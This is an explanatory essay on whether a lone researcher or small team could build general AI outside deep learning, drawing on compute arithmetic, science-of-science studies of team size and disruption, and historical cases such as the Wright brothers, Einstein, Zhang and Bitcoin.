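# How far new AI breakthroughs depend on existing methods, compute and research communities

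## What would it mean to build general intelligence independently?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of one AI system to learn and do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. The best-known companies pursuing it employ thousands of people and fill data centres with specialised chips, and almost all of them rely on one family of methods, deep learning. Some people think that one person or a small team could build AGI without current deep learning methods or large amounts of compute, the calculation needed to make and run an AI system, often because they believe intelligence has a simple core that a few people could find.

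"Independently" and "build" can each mean several things in that claim, and even AGI has no agreed test. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether the model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's own definition is based on economic work, so high scores on puzzles don't settle whether the model meets it, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) pointed out. For Simon Frieder, who founded the non-profit Fields Model Initiative in Vienna, what matters is how efficiently a system acquires the skills for new tasks, rather than how many tasks it can solve after training, according to a press release that appeared as FinanzNachrichten's *Österreichische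 KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

A small project would fare very differently under these definitions. A modest program that learned new things as fast as a child might impress Frieder at once, but it would mean little by the economic standard until it could do people's jobs. The broad definition in the opening sentence is demanding because it requires both learning and breadth in the same system.

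### Networks, training and compute

AI researchers have long disagreed over whether to program intelligence as explicit rules, an approach called symbolic AI, or to let a machine learn it. In the 1970s, for example, researchers taking the symbolic approach asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then statements, which left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. The learning approach goes back to the perceptron, a brain-inspired algorithm that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, traces today's systems back to him.

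A neural network consists of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, or parameter, which is a number that sets its strength. In deep learning the units form many layers, and training means finding good values for the weights. The developer feeds in a batch of examples, compares the network's outputs with the right answers, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly that way. The developer repeats this with new batches until the data or the budget runs out. For a large language model (LLM), each example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next word.

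Developers usually then train the model further, rewarding the answers people prefer. Increasingly, they also train it on coding or mathematics problems that a program can mark. This second kind of training accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, according to Transformer. Developers then freeze the weights and run as many copies as customers will pay for.

All of this takes arithmetic, which engineers count in FLOP (single operations on decimal numbers) and whose speed they give in FLOP per second. For a standard language model the total for the main round of training is roughly

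C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of word-pieces in the training text. Running the network forward costs about two operations per weight for each word-piece, and working out the corrections costs about four more. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion word-pieces, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

How long that would take depends on the machine. A good gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the number formats common in training. It would need a century, though in practice it could not hold the model in memory. A server with eight data-centre GPUs runs at nearly 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and would need about a year. A cluster of 100,000 such GPUs, roughly the size of a frontier training site, would finish within an hour. These are peak speeds, and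 real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of them.

For this claim, a project counts as small if it has at most about ten people and a few dozen data-centre GPUs. With 32 of these GPUs running at peak speed, it could repeat GPT-3's training in about four months, but GPT-3 is no longer a frontier model (one of the most capable systems of its day). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes large-scale AI as needing thousands of specialised chips, but adds that specialised systems have shown impressive abilities in some domains with far less computing power. The difficulty for a small project is building a system that is general.

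### What a project can depend on

Sastry and colleagues name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. They also include the people who produce and combine them. A slightly different breakdown helps in judging how independent a project is. A project can depend on earlier ideas, compute, data and software tools, and other researchers who test, correct and extend the work.

Building general intelligence independently means building it without deep learning, the body of ideas on which almost every leading system is now based. It cannot sensibly mean independence from all past thought, because someone who rejects deep learning still has probability theory, logic, programming languages and seventy years of failed AI programs to learn from, and would be foolish not to use them.

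Ideas are also the easiest thing to borrow. Sastry and colleagues observe that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and that one person's use of them doesn't limit anyone else's. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can stop other people from using them. A researcher working alone can read most of the published literature with an internet connection, but still lacks access to a large computing cluster.

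A project's data and tools can make it depend on other people's work in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a lone programmer downloads an open-weight model, a trained model whose weights anyone can copy and run. Those weights come from a training run that the programmer could never have paid for. Someone who rejects neural networks in principle but has a frontier model write the code depends on such a training run too. Each project has one worker and a small electricity bill, but it still relies on somebody else's data centre. I would not call that cheating, but it is a different achievement from doing the work without that data centre.

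The contribution of other researchers is the easiest to overlook because they don't bill for it. They test a method on cases its inventor never considered, find bugs in the experiments, and apply the idea in fields the inventor doesn't know. Someone working alone can do some of this, but people are bad at finding flaws in their own ideas.

Evidence about one of these dependencies is often of little use in judging the others. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind most current LLMs, used amounts of data and compute similar to those available before. The discovery therefore needed no leap in computing power. But the inventors, a team at Google, may still have depended on earlier work on neural networks and on each other.

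### Finding the idea and building the system

Arguments about lone breakthroughs tend to conflate finding the decisive idea with turning it into a working general system. In the late 1950s, Rosenblatt had a machine that learned by adjusting its connections. By 1971 most of the field had switched to hand-written rules, and the learning approach took the lead only about forty years later, when researchers began to train networks on GPUs. The gap was much shorter for the transformer, but again others developed the idea. Google's researchers introduced the design in 2017, and OpenAI worked out how to scale it up and sell it, as Transformer recounts.

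The claim about small projects has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, an outsider finds the missing idea and publishes it, and a large company trains the system. In the strong form, the outsider also trains the system. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. His estimate lends some support to the weak form but little to the strong one, since DeepMind could use its own computers to train a system based on any idea that turned up.

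Finding a method for general intelligence depends most on earlier ideas and criticism from colleagues, while building the system depends most on compute and data, though the division is not clean. If a method shows its worth only at great scale, a small group may have the right idea but be unable to tell it from many wrong ones. If the right method learned as efficiently as a person does, building the system might take few resources beyond those needed to find the method, and this possibility accounts for much of the appeal of the idea that intelligence has a simple core.

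### Where the claim falls

An AI project can move away from LLMs and still depend on deep learning. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that scaling LLMs will not lead to human-level AI, and his company AMI Labs works on systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other observation. David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which focuses on systems that learn by trial and error. Both companies still train layered neural networks, and each has raised more than $1 billion.

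Hybrid systems are harder to classify. Unreasonable Labs, a start-up with $13.5 million in funding, combines a language model with a symbolic procedure. Such a hybrid still depends on the compute used to train its language model, so it counts as deep learning for the purpose of judging independence.

Resources and method together give four cases, with one example of each:

| | Inside deep learning | Outside deep learning |
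|---|---|---|
| **Large resources** | GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyc |
| **Small resources** | Tiny Recursive Model | NARS |

Resources here include labour as well as chips, which is why Cyc sits in the upper row.

The claim examined here belongs with NARS at the bottom right, the most demanding of the four cases. A small team inside deep learning can use known methods, free software and open-weight models, and can buy chips that suit its calculations. A large organisation outside deep learning lacks most of that, but it can pay people to write tools, gather data and look for errors. A small team outside deep learning has neither advantage, and its hardware suits the work poorly, because GPUs greatly speed up the large, uniform blocks of multiplication in neural networks but help much less with branching logical rules.

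A small group working outside deep learning has the least help from existing research, but it may not have the worst odds. If deep learning can reach generality only with enormous compute, a small group has no chance with it and would do better to try something else. This argument is coherent, but it requires a method that the rest of the field has missed and that needs far less compute. A tiny neural network that does well at puzzles is poor evidence that such a method exists, because it shows how far a small team can get with deep learning's own tools.

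Few prominent doubters have made that bet. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

### What a rival would have to beat

The strongest systems of late 2026 set a high bar. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the underlying model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7% on 3 September on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*; a different test setup raised the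 score to 99.9%. The bar is also rising. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. However, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust.

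A new method at an early stage has to compete for attention with existing AI systems. A program that held a sensible conversation or wrote a short proof would have caused a sensation in 2015, but today it would look like a weak chatbot. This doesn't affect whether the method is right, but it still matters, because a project that nobody notices gets no critics, successors or money for a larger test.

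Current models leave room for other approaches. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a critic of the steeper forecasts, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest.

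The most promising weakness for a small project to work on is probably the amount of experience machines need to learn. A learner in Florida must log 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. A small team could show that a method narrows this gap by testing it on small problems, with little data and cheap hardware.

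## What do studies of science say about lone researchers and small teams?

Nobody has yet built general intelligence, so there is no record of how often small teams succeed at it. The nearest evidence comes from sociologists and economists who have counted discoveries, papers and patents in other fields and looked at who produced them. Their work bears on how far a project depends on earlier ideas and other researchers, but it has little to do with compute.

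### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) recounts that they searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have invented the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

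Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, went further in 1961, arguing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, whose contemporaries never learned of many of his discoveries, so other people made them again after his death. On this view, a discovery becomes possible once the things it builds on exist, and it matters little who makes it.

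If Merton is right, a lone researcher could find a simple method for general intelligence, but others could find it independently, probably soon afterwards. Merton also thought a scientific genius did the work of many lesser scientists, so such a person might find the method earlier than others would, though nobody knows by how much.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, held that discoveries become nearly inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. Lists of multiple discoveries record the people who succeeded, and we rarely know how many others tried and failed. Merton warned that if too few people work on a problem, its solution may become "anything but inevitable". Most AI researchers now work on deep learning, so a good idea elsewhere could be left for an outsider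 to find, but with fewer people looking, it could also go unnoticed for a long time.

If many people work on a problem independently, and each has a small chance of solving it, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The chance that nobody succeeds is e^−μ, and the chance that exactly one person does is μe^−μ. With μ = 1, 37% of such problems stay unsolved, 37% have one solver and 26% have several. With μ = 3, only 5% stay unsolved and 80% have several solvers. The whole field is therefore likely to have missed a major idea only if μ was low for that idea.

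Real discoveries don't fit this model well. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined Merton's list of 264 multiple discoveries and Dean Simonton's list of 1,434. In both, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. One would expect this if researchers crowd around some problems and neglect others, so the overall frequency of multiple discoveries is a poor guide to what happens on neglected problems.

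Critics of these lists also ask when two discoveries count as the same. The six inventors of the electric railway built different machines, which count as one invention only under a broad label. The share of discoveries that count as multiple therefore depends on how they are described, ranging from almost all with vague descriptions to almost none with exact ones. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an online essay sympathetic to the idea, admits that a convincing proof would require rerunning history.

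Li and colleagues used citations to test whether breakthroughs come in multiples, meaning that different researchers make the same discovery independently. They took 12,564 influential papers that later authors tended to cite in place of earlier work, and treated papers as versions of one discovery if they had replaced the same earlier paper in later citations. They concluded that breakthroughs do come in multiples, but their method can count papers as independent when they aren't. For example, they count the 1953 papers on DNA by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling as independent, although Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data.

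In AI, it matters a great deal what counts as the same idea. Two people may both think of a machine that learns by predicting what comes next, but only one may have a version that works. History is fairly good evidence that several people will think of the broad idea, but much weaker evidence that a small group will find the particular version that works.

### Why research moved to teams

In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi compared papers and patents over several decades. They found that teams were producing a growing share of the work across most fields, and that other researchers cited team papers more than solo ones. Of the 42 million journal papers from 1954 to 2014 in one large database, 78% had more than one author. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, however. A team has more people to publicise its paper and often more funding, so a higher citation count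 doesn't prove that teams have better ideas.

Nobel Prize-winning papers also had larger teams on average, with 6.45 authors compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same broad domain and decade (Huang and Xie, 2026, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*). A few papers from giant physics collaborations could raise the winners' average a lot, so it isn't a reliable guide to the team size of a typical winning paper.

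In 2009, Benjamin Jones argued that teams have grown because of what he called the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. People respond by training longer and specialising more narrowly, so they need colleagues who know the rest. In records of US inventors, Jones found that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork had all increased over time. Other changes, such as employers demanding more qualifications, could also explain part of the pattern.

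The burden of knowledge is heavy for anyone who wants to train a frontier model, because the work takes expertise in chips, networking, data and optimisation that one person can hardly master. It may be lighter for someone starting from a different theory of intelligence, who can skip much of the deep learning literature but still needs to study earlier failures.

### Measuring disruption

The best-known evidence in favour of small teams comes from Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2019 and covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They wanted to separate work that opens a new direction from work that extends an existing one, which citation counts alone can't do. For this they used the disruption index:

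D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later papers cite the new work without citing its sources, as if it had replaced them.

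Suppose ten later papers cite a paper. Seven cite none of its references, and three cite at least one. Another ten papers cite its references but not the paper itself. Then D = (7 − 3) / (7 + 3 + 10) = 0.2, which is mildly disruptive. If three of the citing papers cited none of its references and seven cited at least one, the score would be −0.2, and the paper would count as developing earlier work.

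The preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) reports that solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely to produce a highly cited paper but very unlikely to produce a highly disruptive one. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work and were recognized later.

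Part of this effect could reflect the kinds of work that small teams choose. But when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and accounted for subject matter, nearly two thirds of the effect remained. They found the pattern in about 90% of disciplines. Computer and information technology was one of the consistent exceptions, but researchers in that field publish mostly at conferences, and the database covered only journals. AI researchers also publish mostly at conferences, so the study is weaker evidence about AI than about most other fields.

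Wu and colleagues also found that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged major government funding, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. This weakens the case for simply giving small teams more money. They suggest that reviewers may favour safe proposals, or that a team may feel bound to the plan it promised. An unfunded AI project avoids those pressures but has less money to test its ideas.

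### The dispute over the index

The index depends on the length of a paper's reference list. Suppose the paper in the ten-citation example had also cited one classic work. If two of the seven papers that cited none of its original references also cite the classic, i falls to five, j rises to five and D drops to zero, although the discovery is the same. Larger teams cite more references, and reference lists have grown over the decades as part of a trend called citation inflation.

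After controlling for this trend, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found that disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between papers with two authors and papers with 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they regard as noise.

Gaps in the databases cause a different error. If the references in the example are missing, all ten citing papers count towards i, j and k are zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes a widely reported fall in disruption over time to faults in the data. The scores of the smallest papers are especially unstable, because one missing citation can move a score from −1 to 1, according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025).

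That work also identifies a problem with multiple discoveries, where two groups discover the same thing. If one group cites the other, later papers that cite both count towards j for the citing group's paper, which can make a breakthrough look like a minor extension of the other group's work. This weakens Li and colleagues' attempt to find multiple discoveries, since they began by selecting papers with high scores.

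Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, doubt that the index measures innovation at all. A paper with three citations can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references. In the data behind an article in *Science* on ageing researchers, Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras think citation habits in small or poorly funded research systems are a more likely explanation for the high shares than a wave of breakthroughs.

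Correcting for the number of references isn't straightforward either. Large teams might be less disruptive because they engage with more existing work. If so, comparing only papers with equally long reference lists would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) finds some evidence for this but warns that omitting the correction risks bias from citation inflation.

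In October 2026, Huang and Xie reported an analysis of 47 million papers that reproduced the decline in disruption as teams grew. They then randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those of solo authors. After that, disruption rose with team size.

Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. Papers by solo authors averaged 0.19, and those by teams of ten or more averaged 0.25. They tested the measure on six collections of recognised breakthroughs, including work that had won Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. A recognised paper had a 94% to 98% chance of scoring above an ordinary one on the new measure, compared with 26% to 79% on the old one. Huang and Xie caution that these results don't show what would happen if a given team added another author.

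Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They used the example of a Nobel-winning paper that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, from sodium atoms. Another group had already made one from rubidium, so the sodium paper extended a known result. Its score is −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new measure.

This happens because the new measure averages a paper's scores against each of its references. If N papers cite a work and C papers cite one of its references, the score against that reference can't be lower than 1 − 2C/N. For a work with 1,000 citations and a reference with 100, the minimum is 0.8. Most of a famous paper's references have far fewer citations than it does, so famous papers score high whether they overturned earlier work or extended it. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index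 classed as developing earlier work, the new measure classed 106 as disruptive. Large teams' papers attract more citations, which could also explain some of their higher scores.

Lin and colleagues then compared papers with equally long reference lists, in a set of 9.4 million. Teams were still more likely than solo authors to produce strongly developmental work. That is good evidence that large teams often develop existing ideas, but it does not establish the claim that matters for a lone breakthrough, which is that small teams produce more of the highly disruptive work. Whether small or large teams appear more disruptive depends on how reference lists are treated, so the result doesn't justify much confidence in either.

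### Lone inventors and outsiders

*Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (Singh and Fleming, 2010) found that collaboration made very poor inventions rarer and very successful ones more common among US patents. Lone inventors therefore failed more often, without the additional spectacular successes that might be expected when no colleague talks them out of strange ideas. Colleagues weed out bad ideas and also bring more ideas to combine.

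Part of the advantage came from the variety of technical experience in a team and the number of people its members had worked with elsewhere. Varied experience did relatively more to prevent failures, while outside collaborators did relatively more to produce breakthroughs. However, patents are a narrow sample because they omit most scientific theories and every project that ended before anyone filed an application.

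*Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* argues that the advantage of teams also depends on how far an invention can be split into parts. Work on a frontier AI system is easy to split, with separate people handling data, chips, training and testing. A new theory of learning may be harder to divide, so someone who can hold the whole problem in mind might lose little by working alone.

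In 2010 Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied contests in which companies posted scientific problems that their own staff couldn't solve. Solvers were more likely to win when their expertise was further from the problem's field, plausibly because they brought methods that insiders hadn't considered.

But in these contests, a company had already done much of the outsider's work by choosing the problem, describing it and deciding what would count as a solution. General intelligence is far from having such a description, as the earlier disagreement over definitions shows. A contest also needs only one winner among many entrants, so outsiders as a group may be quite likely to solve a problem even though each of them is very unlikely to do so.

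In 2013 Brian Uzzi and colleagues studied how influential papers combine earlier work. They checked whether pairs of journals in each paper's references appeared together more or less often than chance would predict. The papers with the greatest impact tended to combine mostly conventional pairings with a few unusual ones. Journals are a crude stand-in for ideas, and readers may simply cite a paper more when most of it is familiar. Still, the finding suggests that even an AI researcher who abandons deep learning should change only one or two basic assumptions and keep everything else that works.

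Larger groups make more unusual combinations only up to a certain size. Wu and colleagues found that surprising mixtures of journals became more common up to about eight to ten authors, then declined, eventually becoming less common than among solo authors. They suggest that a paper is more likely to combine two distant ideas when one person, or a few, already know both.

### From averages to one extreme event

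About 28 million of the papers from 1954 to 2014 had at least one citation, so the top 5% in Wu and colleagues' comparison includes well over a million papers. A method for general intelligence would be among the most important discoveries in history, so knowing who writes the top million papers is of limited help in predicting who would find it.

Small differences in spread can matter a great deal at that extreme. Suppose the quality of research follows a bell curve, and solo work has the same average as team work but a spread 10% wider. Solo papers would then be about 35% more likely to reach the level that 5% of team papers reach, and nearly ten times as likely to reach a level that only one team paper in 3.5 million reaches. If team work had the wider spread, teams would have the advantage instead. Real discoveries needn't follow a bell curve, and the studies can't measure spread precisely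 enough to show which group has the advantage at the very top.

The studies also miss unpublished failures, because their databases contain finished papers and patents. A lone researcher who works on intelligence for 20 years and publishes nothing never appears in the data. People mostly work alone on problems that one person can finish, so comparing solo papers with team papers can't show what happens when a small team takes on a job that may need a data centre.

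Solo authors write many highly cited papers, so it would be wrong to rule out an important idea coming from a small group. But the patent results make it hard to claim that working alone is an advantage in itself.

Wu and colleagues, like Huang and Xie, define a team by the names on a paper, so their findings are not evidence about people who work in isolation. A solo author may work in a large department and have a former supervisor who reads drafts and reviewers who find mistakes. Merton called the "Robinson Crusoe of science" a figment, because even the most isolated researcher inherits knowledge and takes up problems that others have made important. An AI project with three members can have hundreds of informal collaborators if it publishes its code and answers criticism. If it does neither, others may have to rediscover its results, as happened with Cavendish's unpublished work.

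## What did famous lone breakthroughs inherit from others?

People who think a small group could build general intelligence often cite famous breakthroughs by one or two people, while doubters point to the earlier work those people built on. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, Einstein's special relativity, Yitang Zhang's theorem about prime numbers, Bitcoin and the nuclear chain reaction are useful examples because they required very different amounts of work after someone had the idea.

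### The Wright brothers

Orville and Wilbur Wright ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, and neither had been to university. In 1899 Wilbur asked the Smithsonian Institution what to read about flight. The Smithsonian recommended three works and enclosed several pamphlets, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*. One pamphlet was by Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896.

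The Wright brothers joined a community of experimenters who already published their designs, copied one another's, and exchanged letters and visits. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) compares this sharing to open-source software. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had written one of the three recommended works, corresponded with the brothers and spent weeks at their camp in North Carolina.

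Their first gliders relied on a published formula for lift, which appears in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*:

L = C × k × S × V²

Here S is the wing's area, V is the speed of the air, k is a constant for air pressure, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. The Wrights took C from Lilienthal's tables. According to NASA, their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift the formula predicted, so they suspected that C or k was wrong.

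Chanute helped the Wrights look for the error. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), Wilbur thanked him for some of Lilienthal's data and responded to his remark that experimenters had found k to be 0.005 in natural wind but 0.003 in still air. Replacing the traditional value of 0.005 with 0.0033, which is close to the modern value, cuts the predicted lift by a third. Much of the remaining gap probably came from applying Lilienthal's values of C, measured on a long, narrow wing, to a stubbier one.

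To get better data, the brothers built a wind tunnel from a six-foot wooden box, with a fan that blew air through it at about 25 miles an hour. They put small model wings on a balance inside and read the forces from a pointer. In about two months they tested more than 200 surfaces, according to the National Park Service's *Wright Brothers National Memorial*. They owed Lilienthal more than their own account suggests. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights recalled that they had thrown out all the existing data by then, but the tunnel had shown them, to their surprise, that Lilienthal's tables were largely correct, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

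The Wrights' main invention was a way to control the machine. Lilienthal and Chanute had balanced their gliders by having the pilot shift his weight, which would not work for a large aircraft. The Wrights had the pilot twist the wings so that the wind restored the balance, and they linked this to a movable rudder. They also worked out their own theory of propellers, because marine engineers had only rules of thumb. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than their rivals had managed. The petrol engine came from other industries, although their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built the one they used. Flight's *The Wright Machine* (1909) traced the aircraft's ancestry from Lilienthal through Chanute.

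The Wright brothers spent less than $1,000 in total. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian, spent about 70 times as much, much of it government money, on a machine that failed. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) draws these figures from David McCullough's biography. The Wrights' total excludes their own labour, which would have been most of the cost. Their longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and their 1904 machine still sometimes rolled over in turns. They did not have a practical aircraft until 1905.

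The Wrights were a small team, but they learned from an open community during the years that mattered most. Once they saw commercial potential, they stopped sharing and applied for a patent. Chanute criticised them for this after they had learned so much from others, according to WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation*.

### Einstein and special relativity

In 1905, while working as a patent examiner in Bern, Albert Einstein published his first paper on special relativity. It addressed a problem that physicists had been struggling with for years. They thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether, but in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Einstein's paper had no list of references, which helps explain its reputation as a work of solitary genius.

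The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz tried to explain such failures with equations relating the measurements of two observers in relative motion. In their final form, the equation for time is

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where t and x are the time and position of an event for one observer, t′ is its time for the other, v is their relative speed and c is the speed of light. Lorentz regarded t′ as a mathematical convenience. In 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that moving observers who set their clocks by exchanging light signals would arrive at roughly this time. He corrected Lorentz's equations in June 1905, the same month that Einstein submitted his paper.

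Einstein knew Lorentz's work of 1895 but apparently not his later equations, so he derived them himself. He assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and that they all measure the same speed of light. The equations follow from these two assumptions without an ether, and t′ is the time on the moving observer's clock. At 60% of the speed of light, γ is 1.25, so a stationary observer finds that the moving clock runs at 80% of the normal rate.

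Einstein needed no equipment to develop special relativity, and his 1905 paper thanked only his friend Michele Besso. He still needed other people to find out whether the theory was true. Max Planck took it up within months, and in 1908 Hermann Minkowski recast it as a geometry of space and time. Walter Kaufmann's measurements of fast electrons seemed to contradict it at first, and physicists needed several more years of experiments to resolve the conflict.

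Late in life, Einstein judged that special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905. This fits Merton's view that discoveries happen when their ingredients are available. Einstein may have sped up the discovery by only a few years, though Lorentz and Poincaré had most of the mathematics and still kept the ether.

### Zhang and the gaps between primes

Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof is probably the best modern example of a lone breakthrough. Zhang was then a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire with very few publications. He proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs differ by just two, like 11 and 13, but before Zhang nobody had proved such a result for any fixed limit, however large.

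Zhang started from a method that Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had introduced in 2005. It depends on how evenly the primes up to a large number x spread over the possible remainders when divided by q. A theorem from 1965 guarantees that, on average, they spread almost evenly as long as q stays below about x^(1/2). Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım showed that a fixed limit on the gaps would follow if anyone could raise the exponent even slightly above 1/2.

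Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million built on a method by Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım. To prove such a bound, their method needed primes up to x to be spread evenly, on average, among the possible remainders after division by q, for q up to a power of x greater than 1/2. Experts tried for years to get past 1/2 in the form the method required, and failed. Zhang made the small but extremely hard increase to 1/2 + 1/584, for values of q that have no large prime factors. Yoichi Motohashi and Pintz had already shown that this restricted version would be enough, and Zhang's argument also drew on estimates that other mathematicians had developed in the 1980s.

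The *Annals of Mathematics* accepted Zhang's paper about five weeks after he submitted it. Terence Tao then organised an online collaboration called Polymath, in which mathematicians improved each step of the argument in public. Within months they reduced the limit from 70 million to 4,680. In November 2013 James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, announced a different method that gave 600 and did not need Zhang's hardest step. Tao had found much the same method independently. A second round of Polymath built on Maynard's idea and reached 246 in 2014.

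Zhang had already proved his theorem without Polymath, and the largest later improvement in method also came from people working alone. Polymath, often cited as evidence for the value of large groups, was very good at refining a proof.

### Bitcoin

An unidentified person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published a paper describing Bitcoin in 2008 and released the software in January 2009. Bitcoin was designed to let strangers keep a shared record of payments, called a ledger, without needing a bank to stop anyone from spending the same money twice.

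Almost every component of Bitcoin came from earlier work. David Chaum proposed using cryptographic keys as pseudonyms in 1981. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described how to link documents in a chain, so that nobody could alter an old one without changing everything after it. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor suggested making email senders solve a computational puzzle, which would take little computation for an ordinary user but a lot for a spammer. Adam Back independently came up with a simpler version in 1997.

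Back's version uses a hash function, which turns any input into a string of bits that is effectively random. Suppose the puzzle is to find an input whose output begins with ten zeros. Each attempt has a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance of success, so finding an answer takes about 1,000 attempts, but checking it only requires computing the hash once.

Nakamoto used solutions to such puzzles to protect the ledger, whereas earlier proposals had treated them as money. Whoever solves the next puzzle may add a batch of payments and receives newly created coins, but loses the reward if the other participants reject the batch. The ledger's security gives the coins value, and that value motivates people to use computing power to secure the ledger. Researchers had studied for decades how unreliable computers can reach agreement, but they had not thought of paying participants to be honest. Nakamoto cited none of that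 research, and many academics still thought Bitcoin couldn't work when it was already running.

Bitcoin's original software was good enough to start with, but it had serious flaws. In August 2010 someone exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins, and the developers had to release a fix within hours. *Research Perspectives and Challenges for Bitcoin and Cryptocurrencies* (Bonneau, Miller and colleagues, 2015) reports that the currency was worth billions of dollars before anyone had analysed the design in depth. Researchers later found attacks and hidden properties, and open-source developers made many changes.

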